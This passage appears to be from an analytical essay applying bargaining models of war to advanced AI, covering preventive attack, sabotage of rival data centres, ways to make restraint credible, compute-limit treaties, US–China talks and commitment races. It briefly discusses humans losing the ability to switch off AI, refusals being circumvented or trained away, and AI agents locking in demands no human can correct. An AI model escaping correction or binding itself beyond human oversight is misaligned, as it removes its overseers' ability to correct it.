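A deal can hold at 0.6 or below whoever sets the terms. Above 0.8, no way of bargaining tomorrow can prevent war today.

### How large a shift leads to war

Under Powell's general condition, no deal can hold and war follows if the amount that the rising side can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than a war today would destroy. In the example, this amount grows by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, and war would destroy only 0.2.

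Powell also works out the condition for a prize that renews itself for ever. Let p be the rising side's chance of winning now, let Δ be the increase in that chance, and let d be the fraction of the prize's value that war destroys. If both sides care nearly as much about the future as about the present, the comparison is between these average payoffs for the declining side:

- Fighting now gives it (1 − p)(1 − d).
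- If it waits, the rising side will insist on at least (p + Δ)(1 − d), so the declining side keeps at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

Fighting is better if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the jump in the chance of victory and d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a jump of more than 0.25 leads to war. If it destroys a tenth, a jump of more than about 0.11 is enough.

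The speed of the shift in power matters because the rising side can compensate its opponent in advance only with what exists before the shift. If the rising side gains strength slowly, the declining side can collect a large share for a long time, and its later losses count for less because they are far off.

The same reasoning applies to parties that are not states. People who can still switch off an AI system but expect to lose that ability would be in the declining side's position.

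### First strikes, strategic ground and indivisible prizes

Powell wanted "commitment problem" to be more than a label for any war that private information cannot explain. A single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, underlies several causes of war that Fearon had treated separately.

Suppose two evenly matched sides are dividing a prize worth 1. Each would win a war with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.35 if the other side did, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A side that strikes first expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, so neither will settle for half, even though an even split would preserve the whole prize. A side that chooses to negotiate gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to its opponent. Powell counts this as a shift in power, because the side's chance of victory falls from 0.65 to 0.35 while it negotiates. A cyber weapon that works only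 until the other side finds the flaw it exploits could create the same pressure to strike first.

The prize may be a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. Giving up such ground makes it harder to resist the next demand. Fearon showed in a later model that this does not always cause war. If each small concession changes the odds only a little, the stronger side takes one concession after another, always leaving its opponent just willing to accept. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, brings a jump in strength. Powell found that if war always destroys a fixed fraction d of the value, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause it, which is the same threshold as before. Large supplies of advanced AI chips might be a modern prize of this kind.

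Indivisible prizes also create a commitment problem. Fearon briefly considered letting the parties draw lots for a prize they cannot divide. Suppose each side values the prize at 1, has a 0.5 probability of winning a war for it, and would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A fair lottery is worth 0.5 to each side and war only 0.4, so both should prefer the lottery. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and can still expect 0.4 from fighting. The lottery prevents war only if the loser can commit to accepting the result. Powell compares it to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves the cost of a trial only if the losing party cannot then go to court.

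The same reasoning applies to risk-seeking parties, who Fearon had thought might refuse every deal. A lottery with the same odds as the war would give them the same gamble without the destruction, but they too lack a way to hold the loser to the result.

Shifts in power within a country can also lead it to war. A ruling faction may expect to stay in office if it wins a war and to lose office if it compromises. Its domestic opponents would be better off if they could credibly promise the faction as much after a compromise as it expects from the war, but once in power they would have no reason to keep that promise.

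Powell describes another route to war that does not require a shift in power. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to ask whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. A long and expensive AI race could lead governments to reason similarly.

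### A rival about to gain a decisive advantage

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a 2025 paper by the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, applies this theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. States normally have some reason to keep their promises even without a world government, because a state that breaks a treaty can expect to lose trade, allies and military cooperation. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence would no longer need to fear these losses. Its rivals therefore have little reason to rely on promises it made earlier, and a strong reason to attack before it gains that advantage.

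Delaney stresses that the rivals would not object to superintelligence itself. If they could be sure of receiving a share of the wealth it creates, they would much prefer that to a nuclear war.

Powell's arithmetic shows why a decisive advantage is worse than an ordinary shift in power. Suppose that two sides are evenly matched now, but one will soon be certain to win a war. War now would destroy 60% of everything they value, so each side expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from fighting. If a later war would be just as destructive, the dominant side could get only 0.4 by fighting, so the weaker side might keep as much as 0.6 and has good reason to wait. But if the dominant side could later win at no cost, it could insist on everything, and the weaker side would do better to fight now for an expected 0.2.

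So the weaker side can count on keeping only what the stronger side would lose too much by taking. In the later *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory nearly certain from one that also means the winner would lose almost nothing. With only the first, the United States might leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from its own rapid growth, end profitable trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

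### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to act on this fear. They argue that great powers will stop any rival that races alone towards superintelligence, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing its data centres or power supply. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state knows that a bid for dominance will end in sabotage, none should expect to gain by making one. They think this situation largely exists already, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

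Delaney restates the argument as three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and gives a probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- If it does, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60%).

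Together these give a probability of about 25%. The roles could also be reversed. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a much less alarming conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They considered three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lead to preventive war, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Demonstrating Restraint* places their estimate and that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at opposite extremes of the debate.

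Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a version of the study that Burdette and Demelash wrote for the research organisation RAND. That version lists four factors in the decision to attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if the change is rapid and the first state to develop AGI keeps its lead. They must also believe that force can prevent this without causing a general war that would be just as bad for them. War is unlikely because leaders would have to hold so many of these beliefs at once.

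The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A successful cyberattack on a training run counts as sabotage under MAIM, but few people would call it a war, so one could consistently expect a good deal of covert sabotage and very little open war. Delaney's 25% is also the chance that sabotage works and the United States gives way, which excludes attacks that lead to escalation and attacks that the United States disregards.

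Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This fits Powell's model, although most of the debate is about nervous laggards. In the model, the attacker is whichever side expects to decline, which can be a leading state whose rival is catching up. Such a state may also have better weapons and less to fear from retaliation. Eisenhower, too, was in the stronger position when he considered war.

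### Whether AI could give a decisive advantage

Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. Once AI systems do most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, because chips and algorithms can still be improved a great deal. The leading country could then use its advantage to build industrial strength and new weapons. A reader who had also studied the question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because it is hard to remove an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

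Fearon has since made this objection in detail, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroys practically all of its opponent's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

An attacker striking first would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Even a very intelligent system would struggle to estimate its chance of success, and the opponent could use decoys to make this harder. A cyberattack on command systems might work for a while, but states can isolate these systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now.

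Missile defence has a different problem, because nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. A state that feared its opponent would build a perfect missile defence could smuggle small nuclear devices into the opponent's cities or release them from underwater vehicles near ports. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

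Fearon's best example is North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has had little success coercing it despite being superior in almost everything else. AI-driven growth would be another advantage of the kind that has not helped the United States there. If this is right, a war of conquest would still be ruinous after power shifted, and the weaker side would keep a great deal without trusting the stronger side's promises. Fearon therefore sees little reason for a preventive attack.

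This seems to me the strongest sceptical argument, but it has limits. It depends on states having well-protected nuclear forces and time to respond to new threats. Fearon concedes that AI might make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that the scramble to restore deterrence could itself be dangerous. The argument does not cover non-nuclear states unless an ally protects them. It also does not rule out an AI that could manipulate an opponent's leaders at will, although Fearon considers such powers fanciful and doubts that anyone could plan for them.

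Leaders may also attack because they believe in an advantage that is impossible. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from the technology, regardless of what it can do. Mistaken expectations could also favour peace. Another reader of Delaney's essay expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually and attract little notice.

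### Whether rivals would see it coming

A state can launch a preventive attack only if it learns of the threat early enough. Delaney expects the rapid phase of AI progress to last months or years, which should give China time to notice. Delaney also doubts that American companies can keep their technical progress secret from Chinese intelligence. But many influential people in China are sceptical that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Spies can report how a model performs, but predicting how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power is much harder. An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could also leave no time to react.

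Preventive war makes sense only within a limited range of speeds of AI progress. If progress is very fast, the rival finds out too late. If progress is slow, the rival can copy or steal what it needs and never falls far behind, though a chip shortage might prevent it from making good use of a stolen model.

The rival would also have to decide when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but computing power and model abilities grow gradually, so a state could keep each step too small to provoke an attack. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a clear line. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would be. A rival could also begin with minor sabotage to show how seriously it takes the matter while leaving time to negotiate.

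Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, disagrees because speed also leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Transparency can correct a false alarm, but if the shift in power is real, Powell's condition implies that a faster race makes it harder for the rising side to compensate its rival in time.

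### Whether an attack would stop it

Advanced AI depends on a fairly small number of large data centres, whose power lines and cooling are hard to defend. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, from cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage, through the assassination of researchers and missile strikes, to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across much of a continent. China might also corrupt American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust its own models for military work.

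Most of the milder attacks would only delay the United States, which could rebuild, move its computers underground, or spread training over many sites. In Powell's examples a war settles the matter permanently, but sabotage that gains six months leaves the rival with the same problem afterwards, against an opponent that is now angry and better defended. The more severe attacks might gain years, but they carry a much greater risk of nuclear war. Covert attacks are a partial exception, since it is hard to threaten retaliation against an attacker one may not be able to identify.

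The RAND study recommends data centres that are dispersed, hardened and able to take over from one another, because the danger of attack depends so much on whether the attack would work. Supporters of MAIM would consider this a mistake. Delaney notes that anyone who wants sabotage to remain a credible threat should prefer data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the tightest possible cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see what is going on. Protecting data centres can therefore prevent a war, but it can also remove the threat of sabotage that was preventing a race.

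Hardening also takes time, and a rival that watches it happen may conclude that its only chance to attack is now. This is Powell's problem again, with the leader's growing defences as the shift in power. Similarly, easy sabotage discourages racing by a leader that expects to be stopped, but it also makes an attack more tempting to a rival that is unsure whether the leader is racing.

A stable standoff would therefore need a way to verify what each side is doing, as Delaney acknowledges. Otherwise each has reason to make a secret attempt before the other does. China would probably also have to limit its AI development in return, since the United States is unlikely to accept sabotage from a competitor that is racing ahead itself.

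Other proposals try not to rely on threats of attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however fast AI progresses. A state that could survive its rival's success would have less reason to prevent that success. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which would require the leading state to make its promises believable before it has the power to break them.

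## Making restraint believable between states

A state that expects to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a selfish reason to reassure its rivals, who may otherwise attack before it gains that advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would show restraint, meaning that it would leave their sovereignty intact even if AI made it easy to overrun them.

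Critics might call this a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable, even though this made it less able to win a war.

Private companies build the most advanced American AI, but rival states may see little difference between those companies and the government. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

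### How much reassurance a rival needs

Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were overrun and 20 if it fought a preventive war. If q is the chance that the United States will overrun it, its expected loss from waiting is 100q, so it attacks only if q is above 0.2.

The rival cannot be sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain it, or that the United States will abuse it. Suppose the rival assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 to these three claims, each conditional on the ones before. Their product, q, is 0.15, so the rival expects to lose 15 by waiting and 20 by attacking, and it waits. If it were certain that the United States would obtain the advantage, q would be 0.5, its expected loss from waiting would be 50, and it would attack.

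Peace therefore requires less trust when states are uncertain about the technology. With the first two chances at 0.5 and 0.6, the rival will wait as long as it puts the chance of abuse below two-thirds. If progress in AI raises both to 0.9, the rival will wait only if it puts the chance of abuse below about a quarter. Reassurance that is sufficient today may therefore fail later, even if nobody's intentions change.

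It could also help if the rival expects to catch up eventually, because American restraint would then only have to last until that point. Doubt about whether an attack would work could help too. If a preventive war would remove the danger only half the time, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

Some attempts at reassurance could backfire. A new American rule about AI-derived weapons might lead the rival to think that such weapons are close. If the rule lowered the rival's estimate of abuse from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised its estimate that the United States would obtain the advantage from 0.6 to 0.8, q would rise slightly, to 0.16. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, because such a rule is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

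### Attaching a cost to the promise

Leaders can try to make a promise more believable by paying for it in some way. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost:

| Device | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that leaders would suffer for breaking |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
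| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers them if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party |

They compare these devices in a series of simple games. The American government is either restrained and gains nothing by overrunning the rival, or aggressive and gains a lot. Only the government knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the United States acquires the advantage and decides whether to use it. Suppose each side loses 20 in a war, as before, and an aggressive government would gain 50 by overrunning the rival.

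A government that ties its hands accepts a penalty that it will suffer only if it overruns the rival. A penalty of 60 is enough to deter an aggressive government, which would lose 10 by going ahead. With a penalty of 30, it would still gain 20. Both kinds of government will accept the larger penalty, since refusing it would bring on a preventive war. The rival still doesn't know which kind it faces, but neither kind would now gain by overrunning it.

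(The signal can reveal the government's type in one special case. An aggressive government may so dislike leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it would rather fight now than accept the penalty.)

A large enough penalty is hard to find in practice. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country gained. A dominant state would also have little to fear from other states, as Delaney argued. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, meaning that a penalty that looks large today may look small to a state with a decisive advantage. The United States would still suffer some penalty, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have outgrown its rivals and kept its good name, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough by itself.

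Sunk costs cannot make restraint believable in these games. A restrained government will pay up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive government will pay up to 70, because a successful bluff avoids the war and lets it gain 50 later. Both will pay for a signal that costs 15, but only the aggressive government will pay for one that costs 30. An aggressive government will pay any price that a restrained one would, so the payment gives the rival no reassurance.

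This reverses the usual logic of costly signals, in which the honest party is willing to bear higher costs. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its promise.

Reducible costs work better. The standard illustration is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. It recovers part of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest reverse this by having the state put down a deposit that it gets back if it keeps the peace. In the example, a deposit of 50 or more would stop an aggressive government from attacking. The arithmetic is the same as for tied hands, but the penalty no longer depends on voters or foreign governments being angry enough to impose it.

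### When the government changes

These games assume that a government's aims stay the same, but elections and appointments change them, and holding power might too. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. Suppose everyone knows that today's government is restrained, but there is a 0.3 chance that an aggressive one will be in office when the advantage arrives. If the rival expects an aggressive government to overrun it, it will attack now, because 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.2. Nobody has ever held a decisive advantage, so a leader's past conduct is weak evidence of how they would use one.

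Patell and Guest also present this as a weakness of tied hands, but that seems too pessimistic for their own game, because a penalty of 60 still restrains a later government that would gain 50 by attacking. The change of government matters if the new leaders value dominance at more than 60 or can cancel the penalty. A device that later governments cannot undo is therefore much more useful than one that depends on the good character of the present government.

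### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes it impossible or very difficult for a state to overrun its rivals later. The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack certain abilities, such as designing radically new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could guarantee that systems with these abilities will refuse to use them against other countries, even if the government orders it.

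If the rival fully believed such a guarantee, it would not have to trust American intentions. But nobody yet knows how to provide one. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove or suppress them. Refusals are also unreliable, because users keep finding ways around them. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The United States would therefore have to show that a model refuses to help and that nobody has altered it since.

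The guarantee might have to cover much more than weapons. An AI that helps with ordinary science could contribute to a technology that the military later uses without any AI. Blocking all such research would mean giving up many of the benefits of AI.

AI systems also help build their successors, so the guarantee would last only if each system refused to work on a successor that lacked it. This would be very hard to achieve. It could also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI system's goals if they discover a mistake, and the same technique could make a bad set of principles permanent.

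### Measures within reach

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States begin with less ambitious measures and combine several of them.

Diplomacy is the easiest measure to start. Private assurances prove little on their own, because a state can give them whatever it intends. But officials who meet regularly can point out shared interests, such as curing diseases, and learn whether their counterparts feel reassured. Repeated meetings also give the rival new evidence about whether American aims are changing. If the two sides later want to agree on something stronger, they will already have people who can negotiate it.

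The United States could also have developers write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. It has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty, so the models would be following an existing commitment. But training doesn't always produce the specified behaviour, and a government could have the text changed. A public procedure for changing it would at least give the rival some warning.

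Hardware could provide firmer limits. Researchers have proposed chips with built-in mechanisms to enforce rules on how their owners use them. Such chips might take several years to develop and would not solve the problem of harmless-looking research that leads to weapons.

Officials could restrict access within the government to models that lack the usual safeguards, and record who uses them. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of caution, although that record might not predict how they would use a decisive advantage. The Defense Department could stop using a special status that lets it tell only a few members of Congress about its most secret programmes.

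Congress could demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The law would need careful wording, because existing definitions might not cover such an attack. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is likely to last, more than a week. An hour-long attack by autonomous systems might not meet that definition. Presidents can also delay telling Congress about covert operations, so the law would need to address those delays too.

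If four modest measures each cut the rival's estimate of the probability of abuse by a fifth, the estimate would fall from 0.5 to about 0.2, which is low enough for peace even when the rival is fairly sure that the advantage is coming. This assumes that the measures would fail independently, but a government determined to attack might replace cautious officials, rewrite the specifications and ignore Congress all at once.

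### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Stronger devices would put part of the decision outside the government's control. Patell and Guest consider them speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if the United States overran a rival. The deposit is a reducible cost, meaning that the United States would recover it by showing restraint, so it must be large enough for its loss to matter. A sum that seems enormous now might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The parties could increase the deposit as the economy grows, or use assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

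The date of repayment is also a problem, because the United States could attack once it had its assets back. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which the United States could place in large numbers in a country it has little control over and use remotely for as long as it kept its promise. It might try to seize the chips when it attacked, but it would have to capture them before the host country could destroy them, while also defeating the rival.

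Active shields, which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The locks that states already put on nuclear weapons stop individual officers from using them without authorisation, whereas a shield would have to constrain the whole state. If the United States built active shields, a rival would need to check that they worked as described, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the United States had few other weapons it could use to attack.

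The shield would also have to detect an attack. Its owner might fake one to unlock the weapons, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would favour a test that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler rule, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a certain country's airspace, would be easier to check because the missile only has to determine its own location.

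Automatic degradation would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets if that state struck first. A crude version is a switch that cuts the power to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked similarly. Once a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

An automatic penalty is credible because leaders don't have to decide to impose it, but for the same reason a false alarm could be disastrous. An enemy might stage one to disarm the other side. A way to cancel the penalty would reduce this danger, but a dominant state might use it to escape punishment.

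### Agreeing not to build it

States could also agree that nobody will build AI that might give one of them a decisive advantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose such an agreement, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Their main concern is that superintelligence would escape human control and cause human extinction, but a halt would also prevent the shift in power that could lead to a preventive war.

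The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using current AI, but developers could not train new models on that scale.

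The agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The agreement would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect.

Scher and colleagues think every country would eventually have to take part. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, others might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and it could sanction countries that refused to join. If necessary, it would suppress their AI development, which could itself lead to war, particularly if the country had nuclear weapons and did not share the coalition's fears.

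The proposal acknowledges that the agreement would sacrifice useful technology, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. Inspections might also reveal secrets. Governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement, so the proposal includes a series of smaller steps towards it. A government that doubts the danger of extinction would see less reason to accept these drawbacks, although it might still want to avoid a war.

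A ban is also a promise, and a state could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it. But a state that cheated would start some way from a decisive advantage, so other states that noticed in time could respond while they were still strong. A promise of restraint, by contrast, has to hold when the rival may no longer be able to respond. I think this difference is the main strategic argument for a ban, and its strength depends on how early other states can detect a violation.

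### What inspectors could detect

Large training runs leave physical evidence. They need thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose looking for these chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. At known sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. They would need regular physical access at first. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later take over some of this work, but developers have not yet built them.

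Small groups of chips are harder to find. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. The limit on unmonitored chips would therefore slow secret violations of the ban, but it would not stop smaller unapproved runs.

Algorithms also improve, so developers can train a better model each year with the same amount of computation. A limit on computation that is safe today may not be safe later, and a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues believe their measures would be sufficient if states adopted them now, but warn that advances in AI could make the measures less effective.

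Restraint in using powerful AI is even harder to verify. Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, explain that a rival would have to be sure that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to overrun it, and that there are no others. Methods for testing the known systems are at an early stage, and the systems' developers will want to keep technical details secret. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country. Current methods are therefore better suited to verifying limits on training than promises about how a state will use a model it has already trained.

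### The American–Chinese channel

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Such suspicion is natural when the side proposing limits is ahead. Even so, the two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

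Interest in talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. In September the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China, leaving chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Days later both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

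The channel might be used, for example, when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

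A working communication channel could stop one state from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a state that attacked on purpose could also call it an accident, so the claim alone would prove little. An alert would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included the information needed to stop the AI agent, because an attacker would not want to give that away.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling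 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported a more general appeal from Xi to keep AI under human control. Such a rule could help prevent an accidental war, but it would not reassure a country that fears a deliberate attack, since a human could still order one.

The United States and China also continue to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). After the meeting, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026), which would not reassure a rival trying to estimate its chance of being overrun.

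Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow. He still expects dialogue to help the two countries understand the risks and build some confidence. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would fall well short of inspection, but it would bring together some of the technical experts any later verification system would need.

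## Incompatible demands and early commitments

Two parties that know each other's strength and can bind themselves to any promise may still fight, because they can also bind themselves to demands that cannot both be met. In the earlier example, A might demand 0.65 of the prize and B might demand 0.4.

### The game of Chicken

The standard model of this problem is Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Clifton's agenda uses it to describe threats. Daring means committing to carry out a threat unless the other side gives in, and swerving means making no such commitment. These payoffs, with A's first, come from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*:

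| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to swerve, A should dare and get 5 instead of 3. If A expects B to dare, A should swerve and get 1 instead of −9. The same goes for B, so there are two equilibria in which one side dares and the other swerves. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either side would gain by daring instead.

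In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If B dares with probability q, A gets 5 − 14q on average by daring and 3 − 2q by swerving. These are equal when q = 1/6. When both dare with probability 1/6, each gets 8/3 (about 2.67) on average, and they crash one time in 36.

The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the two sides will play. Each side does best to dare if it thinks the probability that the other will dare is below 1/6. An AI system that has usually got its way against earlier opponents might expect the next one to swerve, and that opponent might expect the same of the AI system.

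They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each side 3 on average. But a side that is sure the other will swerve expects 5, so it would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that if both sides are this confident, no agreement can look like an improvement to both, because their expectations add up to 10 and no outcome is worth more than 6 in total. Each side also has a reason to feign this confidence, since doing so might get it better terms.

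Even with binding agreements, the two sides still have to choose among several possible outcomes. Results called folk theorems show that, with suitable commitments, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each side gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. In this game, each side can guarantee itself 1 by swerving, so (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) all qualify.

### The race to commit first

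If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B's best response is to swerve. B can do the same to A, so each side wants to commit first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this a commitment race, a term from Kokotajlo (2019).

AI systems may be better at keeping commitments than people, who can change their minds after vowing not to give in. A commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to an AI agent. But then nobody can correct a mistaken commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a light-hearted example from outside AI, Red Lobster's offer of unlimited shrimp, which some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy.

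The race to commit is dangerous because the slower side may not learn of the other's commitment in time to give way. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in that demand before either learns what the other has done.

Suppose a fight would leave each side with 10% of the resource, and they would split it evenly if neither locked in a demand. A side that locks in gets 60% if the other holds back and 10% if the other also locks in. A side that holds back gets 50% if the other also holds back and 40% if the other locks in. Locking in therefore gives a larger expected share if the chance that the other side locks in is below one in four.

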